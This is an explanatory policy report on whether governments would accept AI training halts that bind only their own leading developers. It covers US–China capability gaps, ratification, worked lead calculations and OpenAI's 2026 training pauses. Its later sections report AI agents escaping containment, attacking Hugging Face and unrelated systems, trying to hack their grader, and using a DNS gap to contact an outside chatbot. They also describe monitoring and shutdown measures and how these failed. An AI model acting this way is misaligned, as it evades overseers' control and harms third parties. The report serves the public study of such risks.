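# Whether governments would accept AI training halts that bind only their own leading developers

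## What a one-sided training halt is and who would lose by it

A one-sided training halt stops some developers from training an advanced AI model but lets their foreign rivals continue. It is part of a wider debate about slowing AI progress, which *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by AI company employees, pushed into American politics in July 2026. Supporters want time for safety research. But the first company to stop will probably be the leader, and its government would see foreign rivals narrow the gap.

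Training is the stage at which a model gets its abilities. A developer runs a computation, often for months and across many thousands of specialised chips, that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the model predicts text well. Later rounds reward it for finishing tasks. A frontier model is one at or near the most capable level yet reached. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counted three frontier "champions" in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong developers in China.

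A capability trigger is a measured ability or dangerous behaviour that obliges someone to stop training once a model shows it. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help, and the behaviour might be switching off the software that monitors the model. The trigger is only as good as the tests, whether the developer, a government body or an outside group runs them. Some models already come close to such a trigger. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, described the company's Mythos Preview as able to find software vulnerabilities and chain them together autonomously.

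Once a model crosses the trigger, the halt can have one of three scopes. A developer-specific halt binds only the company whose model crossed the trigger. A national halt binds every frontier developer in one country. A worldwide halt binds all frontier developers in all participating states. Developer-specific and national halts are one-sided if foreign rivals may keep training.

A rule that binds every developer can easily stop only one. Suppose every major state signs an agreement that names no country and requires any developer whose model passes a certain hacking test to stop training for six months. Models reach a given ability at different times. When the most advanced model passes the test, its developer must stop, while the others can lawfully keep training until their own models pass. As long as the leader is American, the rule's first effect is to halt training at an American company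 while Chinese companies narrow the gap.

As of December 2026, no international rule requires a one-sided training halt. Whether governments would accept such a rule depends heavily on how much they think they would lose, which depends on how far apart the developers are.

### How far ahead the United States is

The lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The best current figure for the US lead over China is about six months. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally agree on that figure. Most careful estimates fall between four and eight months.

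Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capabilities index, found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

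Then in July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the American lead had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, judging the model's overall performance to be at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, because K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practical use. Government test results fit this larger estimate better. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most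 recent frontier models at cyber tasks.

Part of the disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so no Chinese model exactly matches an American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to estimate the gap anyway. An analyst can measure from the American model just above the Chinese one, measure from the one just below, or fit smooth lines through both countries' releases and compare the lines. Using a single neighbouring model overstates or understates the gap.

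Other figures measure the gap in performance scores rather than time. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", based on a 2.7% American lead in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. If scores near the top rise slowly, a 3% gap can represent half a year's work, so these figures are consistent with the six-month estimate.

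A trigger for a halt tests one dangerous ability, so the lead in that ability matters more than the overall lead. The American lead looks firmer in hacking than in web design. Nearly all the estimates also compare released models, while a halt would stop models still in training. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and outsiders, including foreign governments, can't easily measure a lead that depends partly on models the public can't use.

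### Whose consent a halt needs

Ratification is the domestic approval that makes a signed agreement binding on a state. Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so when all 100 vote, 34 can defeat it. A president can avoid that vote with an executive agreement, which rests on the president's own powers or on authority Congress has already granted. This is faster, but a later president can usually drop the agreement. An executive agreement alone probably would not let a president order a private company to stop a training run. That would ordinarily take a statute, which needs simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature. In practice, it usually also needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Congress could also impose a national halt by statute without any foreign agreement.

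China's constitution lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president ratifies them in line with that decision. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval. The Communist Party's leaders settle the substance beforehand, so a signed agreement is very unlikely to be rejected. American negotiators cannot give the same assurance, and Chinese negotiators know this.

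Apart from any formal vote, a state's security establishment (its defence ministry, armed forces, intelligence services and their advisers) can block an agreement by objecting before anyone signs. Its members will want to know where a halt would leave the country relative to its rivals.

### A worked example

Suppose three developers are placed on a scale measured in months of progress. Developer A, which is American, has just reached the trigger for a halt, at 0. A second American developer, B, is at −2. The best Chinese developer, C, is at −8, which is CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 and at the high end of current estimates. Each developer gains one month of progress for every month it trains. The halt lasts six months, and the US lead is the distance between the best American developer and C.

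| Who stops | A at month six | B | C | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | +6 | +4 | −2 | 8 months |
| Only A; B may pass the trigger | 0 | +4 | −2 | 6 months |
| A at once, B when it reaches the trigger | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 months |
| All US developers at once | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 months |
| All US developers at once, and C's pace halves | 0 | −2 | −5 | 5 months |
| Everyone in both countries at once | 0 | −2 | −8 | 8 months |

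If only A stops, B overtakes it and becomes the American front-runner, so the United States loses two months of its lead, the distance between A and B. A year-long halt would still lose only those two months, because B keeps pace with C throughout. The loss from a national halt has no such limit. The lead afterwards is the old lead minus the months of the halt multiplied by C's pace, so a year-long national halt would put C four months in front.

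So a state with several closely matched frontier developers risks much less from a developer-specific halt than a state with one. If a country has a single national champion (a company whose success its government treats as a national interest), stopping that company amounts to a national halt, and the state loses the full six months. The United States, with three companies at the frontier, is comparatively well placed. China may be too, if the dozens of developers Gul describes are as closely matched as the description suggests.

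The scope that harms the leading state least also adds the least safety. If only A stops, B passes the trigger at month two, so the halt delays the dangerous ability by only two months. To delay it for the full six months, B has to stop as well, and then the United States loses its lead. If B stops only when it reaches the trigger, the lead is no better protected than if all American developers stop on the same day, though the difference matters to the companies because B catches up with A before stopping.

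Companies and governments would therefore rank the scopes differently. Developer A would much rather stop alongside B than stop alone, because a halt for A alone leaves it four months behind a domestic competitor. Washington, counting only the national lead, would prefer a worldwide halt, then a halt for A alone, then a national halt. A worldwide halt keeps C eight months behind for as long as it lasts, a halt for A alone leaves C six months behind, and a national halt in the United States leaves C two months behind. Beijing would rank the three in the opposite order.

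This holds for governments that care only about relative position. A government that fears the model itself might give up several months of lead to delay it, and a follower with the same fear might accept being kept in second place.

The outcome also depends on what happens in month eight, when C reaches the trigger at its normal pace. A has resumed by then and stands at +2. If the rule does not bind China, C carries on and the American lead stays at two months permanently. If the rule does bind China and C stops for its own six months, A pulls away again, and the lead is back to eight months by month fourteen. A trigger rule that every party obeys therefore shrinks the leader's advantage only temporarily. The reduction may last longer if A has published the safety fix that allowed it to resume, since C could then adopt the fix and skip most of its halt. But Washington would have to accept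 the smaller lead first and trust Beijing to stop later, on the evidence of tests run inside a Chinese company.

Negotiators therefore look for conditions. A reciprocal halt is one that a state begins or continues only if its rival does the same. A simultaneous halt is a reciprocal halt that starts for all parties on the same date. A snapback clause frees a party from its halt if a rival resumes training or is caught cheating. Researchers use formal models of mutual pauses to try to work out when such terms hold.

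The results also depend on the size of the starting lead. If the United States starts six months ahead, which is the central estimate, a six-month national halt leaves the two countries level. If it starts four months ahead, the halt puts China two months ahead. Anthropic argued in its paper that tighter chip controls and an end to the copying of American models could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The same halt would then leave a lead of 6 to 18 months. The company has a commercial interest in both policies, but its argument that governments in a close race become reluctant to restrain their developers, for fear of falling behind, is sound enough.

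The example probably makes the halt look better than it is, because it treats a month of progress as a fixed amount. Writing about the shrinking Chinese gap, thezvi remarked that "the months are denser now". If frontier models increasingly help to build their successors, as Anthropic expects, a leader that stops gives up months of faster progress than any it has had before.

### The argument that China would slow down too

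The row in which C's pace halves reflects a serious argument that if Chinese developers advance largely by learning from American models, they will slow when those models stop improving, and the United States will lose far less ground by halting than it appears to. In the newsletter essay *America First*, mtslive pointed to a tension between two claims that Americans, sometimes the same ones, make about China: that it will overtake the United States if the United States slows down, and that it progresses by copying the United States. If the second claim is right, the essay suggested, American restraint might slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, recommended that the United States regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, since slowing American developers slows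 Chinese ones too.

The main channel is distillation, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Analysts in that article also saw other causes for China's progress.

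Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu (now Z.AI) combined. Something must be helping Chinese developers make up for this very large shortage of computing power. Anthropic credits their talent, loopholes in the chip controls, and distillation.

Two sources argue that distillation explains only part of Chinese AI progress. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) called the distillation campaigns serious but said they did not fully explain that progress. Chan pointed to published innovations that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's sparse attention, which cuts the memory and computation a model needs, and Moonshot's more efficient design for handling long texts. The blogger beren (2026) went further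 in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, arguing that training on a frontier model's output gives a new model an efficient start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that cutting it off would not slow that progress substantially.

The nearest thing to an experiment came in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had tightened their safeguards against distillation, and on November 19 a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that Z.AI missed its November date for its next flagship model partly because of the safeguards. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing.

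The Moonshot figure doesn't support the example's assumption that pace would halve, even though the numbers match. Moonshot was talking about chips, and a halt to American training takes no chips away from anybody in China. Only Z.AI's delay bears on distillation, but it is one company's delay, and Z.AI still released a smaller upgrade that same month.

The argument has a deeper problem, which would remain even if Chinese developers depended completely on American models. A training halt does not withdraw the models already on sale. Suppose A's best public model stands at −3 when the halt begins. C, at −8, still has five months of American progress to learn from, so it can run at full speed until it reaches −3, and its pace halves after that. After six months C stands at −2.5, and the American lead is two and a half months instead of the five in the table. If C could only copy, it would stall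 at −3 and never overtake A. Dependence on American releases is therefore much better at preventing China from overtaking the United States than at preserving the American lead. To slow C from the first day, American companies would have to block distillation or hold back releases, and they can do either without halting any training.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, put the issue in its most useful form: what would the gap look like if the United States slowed down? They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research as well as distillation. A halt in American training would reduce only some of that second part, and nobody has published a good measurement of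 its size. The mtslive essay, which called its own case speculation, named the missing number: the proportion of any non-American release that is downstream of public American models.

Several kinds of data would help show how much copying matters. A laboratory could compare two models that differ only in whether their training data includes American models' output. Analysts could track whether Chinese releases slow as distillation gets harder, although the new chip rule came at almost the same time and will make the result harder to interpret. They could also compare the gap between Chinese and American models across abilities. If copying matters a great deal, Chinese models should be weakest where American companies refuse to let their models answer. K3's poor performance on cyber exploits fits this, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offered distillation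 as a possible explanation.

The strongest evidence on whether Chinese developers rely on copying would come from one that has matched the best public American model in some field and has nothing left there to copy. K3's win in front-end coding is an early case, and it counts against the argument that they do, since a developer that only copied should not come out ahead. But K3 is only one model, and front-end coding is a narrow skill. If Chinese developers keep up their speed after reaching parity in several fields, Washington should assume that a six-month national halt would shrink the American lead by close to six months.

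## Washington's answer to the September 2026 call for a slowdown

In September 2026, President Trump's administration refused to help American AI companies slow down before China had agreed to do the same. The companies had asked for something milder than a training halt.

The request followed a summer of incidents. In the worst, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that the whole industry had to slow down. Amodei wrote that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the start of the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. He warned that a swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's but greater abilities might be able to take over the internet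 within six to twelve months.

### What Amodei proposed

The essay's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, work inside the company with access much like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance. Third, democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify that the other side complied. Amodei added that the steps need not come strictly in this order.

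Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and the essay's summary of the plan includes no capability trigger for a halt. The plan is meant to gain time. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

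A slowdown can, however, shrink a country's lead as much as a halt. If every American developer worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their normal pace, the United States would lose six months of its lead, the same as in a six-month national halt. Amodei therefore paired the slowdown with measures to hold China back. In his essay, he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, a line that Castillo and Chan (2026) quoted in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*. Amodei and the White House both wanted to keep the American lead but disagreed about whether the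 United States could slow down and still keep it.

Other company heads backed the call within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the day the essay came out and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that they agreed. The main dissenter was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers train on.

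Governments often reject a restriction when the companies it would bind lobby against it, but in this case most of the leading companies asked for the restriction.

### The replies from Trump, Vance and Sacks

Trump answered on September 13, telling reporters at a golf resort in Ireland that the United States was leading China in AI and that "whoever wins with AI wins". He said guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not come about. The next day, in a phone call with Huang at a conference, Trump called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax.

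Trump wrote in two social media posts that AI needs no guardrail except a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that the administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad or potentially bad things (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Vice President JD Vance said that the administration did worry about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, but that it was odd for so many frontier companies to beg for regulation, which felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026).

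David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI "czar" who shaped much of the administration's policy, accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, which means getting rules written to protect established companies from newer rivals. If a company found its unreleased models frightening, Sacks wrote, it should slow down by itself and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". It already had a selfish reason to do so, since it could face enormous legal liability if its product enabled a damaging cyberattack.

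Trump's and Sacks's criticisms are hard to reconcile. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rule can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them. The charge of capture is somewhat plausible for safety standards with high fixed costs, which a large company can pay more easily than a small one, but much less plausible for a training halt, which binds whichever company is leading.

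Sacks's point about liability is better, but it holds only for disasters small enough for a company to pay for. Amodei's essay put the potential damage from an AI-run network of hijacked computers at hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that could not pay that much has too little to lose from the worst outcomes, and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo them.

A government that refuses to help companies slow down voluntarily is unlikely to accept a treaty that forces them to stop. But Trump was speaking about an American slowdown, seven weeks before midterm elections, and his reported remarks do not address a halt that would also bind China. His phrase about winning suggests that he would rather extend the lead than freeze it.

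The administration's conduct was also less absolute than its language. In June 2026 it had banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their safeguards against hacking. As Garekar noted, it had to use export control law because no AI-specific safety law existed. The ban restricted a leading American developer without asking China for anything in return. It applied to finished models rather than to training, it was short, and the White House decided when to begin and end it. All three features make a restriction easier for a government to accept. They also help explain why the president could reject Amodei's rules and boast of having restrained Anthropic in the same week.

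### The refusal of antitrust cover

American antitrust law, above all the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the deal as an agreement to restrict output, even if their motive was safety. Amodei therefore asked Washington for a waiver. The companies took the request to both Congress and federal regulators, and the administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on the conservative website The Patriot Post, more bluntly told the companies to stop pretending they needed a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

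The suspicion extended beyond Trump's allies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, though they wanted safety talks to go ahead in another form until Washington had what they considered real leadership.

The refusal mainly blocks a national halt that the companies arrange among themselves. A developer that stops alone needs no waiver because it makes no agreement with anyone, and Sacks explicitly approved of developers doing this. Companies also don't need a waiver if a statute orders them to stop.

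Without new legislation, the remaining option is a voluntary halt by a single developer, which does little for safety when a second American developer is close behind. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, similarly warns that if even one major developer defects, the world faces almost as much risk as before. It also notes an argument that the president might be able to use antitrust law to break up coordination that the companies had begun without permission.

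### A pause only if China joins

In November Amodei followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for American legislation. On December 6 he wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026).

The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) quoted the condition more fully. Amodei would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China". He considered the chances of one "very low" and especially doubted that it would last, but thought that governments should try. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the remarks on December 8, its spokeswoman called for a global governance framework based on broad consensus. In the quoted reply,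 she neither accepted nor rejected a pause.

Amodei considered another path more realistic, one that would not require a treaty or verification. Democracies would regulate their own developers and slow China by restricting chip exports and limiting distillation. China would restrain its own developers because powerful AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule.

The reports differ on what would gain an extra year or two for safety research. Reuters attributed the gain to a global pause, while EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) attributed it to the package of lesser measures, and only in an optimistic scenario. If the lesser measures could gain that much time, there would be less reason to take on the difficulties of a treaty.

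By December Amodei, the company head who had argued most prominently for slowing down, agreed with the White House that the United States should not stop alone. He had commercial reasons to hold this view, since Anthropic had gone public only in November and a national halt would have hurt its business. But the view is also consistent with the September essay's promise to preserve the American lead.

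Anthropic still took some unilateral steps. It announced a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors, and according to an earlier EconoTimes headline, it was delaying its next frontier pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) until at least January 2027. Such steps set the United States back very little while other American developers keep training, and Anthropic chooses how long they last.

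### Objections that a simultaneous halt would remove

The most serious security objection to a halt is that the United States would lose its military and cyber advantage. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the strongest official statement of this view in an AI strategy memorandum in January 2026. He wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, in which models do not reliably pursue the aims their developers intended. He also set a goal of putting the newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Since the department relies on commercial developers for these models, a national halt would soon leave it with no new ones to adopt.

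The objection is especially serious for hacking, because a halt triggered by tests of hacking ability would stop further work on the models that cyber agencies most want, whether to break into foreign networks or to find flaws in American ones before an enemy does. If AI also speeds up AI research, a rival that pulled ahead during the halt might keep widening its lead afterward.

The best reply is that American agencies could keep using their most advanced existing model during a training halt. China would gain a better one only if the halt lasted longer than the American lead, and a shorter halt would narrow that lead without eliminating it. Hegseth could answer that deterrence depends on the size of the lead, and that Washington doesn't know precisely enough how far ahead or behind China is in unreleased models to rely on this calculation.

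Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how a small lead in frontier models becomes military domination. Manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars, and a slightly better model changes none of them quickly. This argument is convincing for ships and ammunition but less so for cyberattacks, where the model does much of the work itself and a state needs little industry to use it.

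Another reply is that an AI system its operators can't control is a poor weapon, as when OpenAI's swarm attacked targets nobody chose. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025 to promote faster AI development, conceded that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. Time spent on alignment might therefore produce more usable military systems. That supports some delay, but it doesn't show that the United States can safely delay alone.

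A simultaneous halt would remove most of this objection, because the lead would be the same at the end as at the start. But Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, and China could still use the halt to build more factories and data centres, so American negotiators would probably insist on keeping export controls throughout.

Some of the difficulty of restarting would also disappear. In March 1962, explaining why the United States would resume atmospheric nuclear tests, President Kennedy said that a free society can't keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that may never take place. AI researchers could likewise leave, and companies could commit their chips to other work. In the United States, lawsuits and public opposition might also delay permission to resume, whereas a Chinese developer could probably restart as soon as the Party's leaders allowed it.

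Training is easier to resume than a weapons test, though. A developer can save a model's weights partway through a run and continue later. In the meantime, its data centres can keep serving customers and its researchers can work on safety. OpenAI stopped training for a matter of days in the autumn of 2026 and then restarted it. A pause that short, chosen by the company itself, is weak evidence about a six-month halt that only a government can lift, but it shows that a developer can stop a run without losing it.

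### Objections that a simultaneous halt would leave or create

If the halt includes China, China might cheat. Vance described this fear in a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. An undetected violation would be worse in one respect than open competition, because Washington would believe its lead was safe and would not react.

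Verification is not yet good enough to settle the matter. Leicht and Singer described the science of checking such promises as nascent and said it was unclear what is technically possible. Amodei's embedded evaluators might detect a hidden training run inside an American company, but detecting one in China would require Beijing to let people Washington trusts into Chinese companies and any state facilities where a secret run might take place.

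The earlier worked example, with its eight-month lead and six-month halt, can also show how much cheating and slow restarting would cost.

| What happens | US lead once both sides are training again |
|---|---|
| Only the United States halts, and it restarts on time | 2 months |
| Only the United States halts, and it restarts two months late | 0 months |
| Both halt and restart on time | 8 months |
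| Both halt, and the United States restarts two months late | 6 months |
| Both agree to halt, but China trains secretly for all six months | 2 months |
| China cheats from the start, Washington finds out after one month, and the United States needs two more months to restart | 5 months |

The worst case of a simultaneous halt, with China cheating from beginning to end, leaves the United States in the same position as a national halt would. The risk of cheating is therefore a reason to reject both kinds of halt or to demand better inspection, but not to prefer stopping alone. With a snapback clause, shown in the last row, the United States loses the time Washington needs to discover the violation plus the time American companies need to restart, so a day saved on restarting protects the lead as much as a day saved on detection. The table probably overstates the gain from cheating, because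 a developer that has to hide its chips and electricity use would be unlikely to train at full speed.

Better inspection, however, strengthens another objection, that inspectors could learn American secrets. The AI Action Plan told security agencies to help developers protect their innovations from hackers and insiders, and a treaty would give foreign inspectors insider access. According to Leicht and Singer, embedded evaluators would need to see internal models, logs, processes and communications channels. An improvement to a training method may be simple enough for an inspector to remember, and the leader has more such improvements to lose than the follower.

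A halt might require less intrusive inspection than the pacing that Amodei proposed. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the pace of progress must understand what researchers are doing and how much it improves the models. For a halt, they need to establish only that no large training run is under way, and records of chip use and electricity consumption could show much of that without revealing the researchers' methods.

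Data centres would keep running finished models for customers during the halt, and inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. This would be difficult because the later rounds of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, consist largely of running the model. Inspection would probably have to expose some company secrets. Governments could limit the exposure by letting American evaluators handle American companies' secrets and showing foreign inspectors only the measurements they need, though China would then have to trust more of what the Americans reported.

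The remaining objection is to foreign control over an American company. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A year later the position had hardly changed. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different tone.

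The strongest form of the argument is that any international body able to declare that a model has crossed a trigger would do so against an American company first, because American models will usually reach the trigger first. China would have a say in the decision and would gain from a strict reading of the test. The AI Action Plan had already complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards in international bodies.

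A simultaneous halt doesn't meet this objection if an international body decides when it starts. An agreement could meet it by fixing the test in advance and having each government run the test on its own developers and order them to stop. The White House would then use the same kind of domestic authority over Anthropic that it used in June. This design would protect sovereignty, but it would also make cheating easier because each government would be judging its own companies, so Washington couldn't have complete control over its own companies and still be completely certain about China's.

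### Security officials who favour restraint

Some people with defence backgrounds do not share Hegseth's priorities. In October 2025, Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be made safely and the public strongly supported it. Mullen and Rice had left office and did not need the administration's approval to speak, and their signatures show only that some people with long experience of military rivalry consider a ban compatible with national security.

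Evidence from serving officials is thinner. The News International reported in December 2026 that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, had issued a stark warning about AI after recent breakthroughs raised doubts about encryption. The agency reportedly urged stronger encryption and human control of AI models. The report quoted no official or document, and urging human control is much weaker than urging a halt to training. Still, the agency could come to see a more capable American model as a threat to government secrets as well as an advantage, which would give it its own reason to support a halt.

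## OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped training some of its most advanced models in 2026, once for two weeks and once for eleven days. These pauses are the closest real example of a developer-specific halt, although no government ordered them and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

### The first pause

In July, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased one, escaped a closed test environment and reached the open internet. They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, apparently looking for material that would help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed each kind of work separately before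 letting it resume.

A second worry was Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

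This comes close to a capability trigger, except that OpenAI wrote the test, ran it and chose the response. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not confirmed that Astra was at that level, and it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.

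OpenAI disclosed the main pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had done no reinforcement learning, the later, reward-based stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. The pause was narrower than a full training halt, as OpenAI mentioned no stop to pretraining. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weak points and extend its monitoring. After the two weeks, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather evidence about the models' behaviour.

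OpenAI now required stronger isolation for work that ran code written by models, and automatic monitoring of training and tests in which its most capable models used tools. Staff who received a top-priority alert were expected to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. The monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it covered. Some of it relied on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) pointed out that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown this reasoning is not always an accurate guide to the model's goals.

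OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it had still launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Astra used so much computing power that the company temporarily closed its $200 subscription to new customers.

### The second pause

The new safeguards did not prevent another escape on September 20. An internal research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody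 ended the run by hand for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and the company's service for software developers continued as normal, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

OpenAI said it had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete more adversarial testing before restarting. It also abandoned the run in which the escape took place and planned a new one with more alignment training. A safety failure can thus make a saved model unusable and waste the time and computing already spent on it, so an eleven-day pause can delay a particular model by much more than eleven days.

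OpenAI resumed training without internet access, Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new containment. The models found new routes to the internet and ways out of hardened virtual machines, which are software compartments meant to isolate a program. OpenAI also built a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. An international halt that banned all use of the most capable models could prevent tests like these and so delay the safety work needed to end the halt.

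### When the pauses began and ended

Press reports disagree about the dates, partly because OpenAI announced both pauses after they had begun. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's statements, but those for the first pause are inferred.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training stopped | By August 4 | September 20 |
| OpenAI announced the pause | August 18 | September 25 |
| Training resumed | By August 18 | October 1 |
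| OpenAI announced the restart | August 18 | October 23 |

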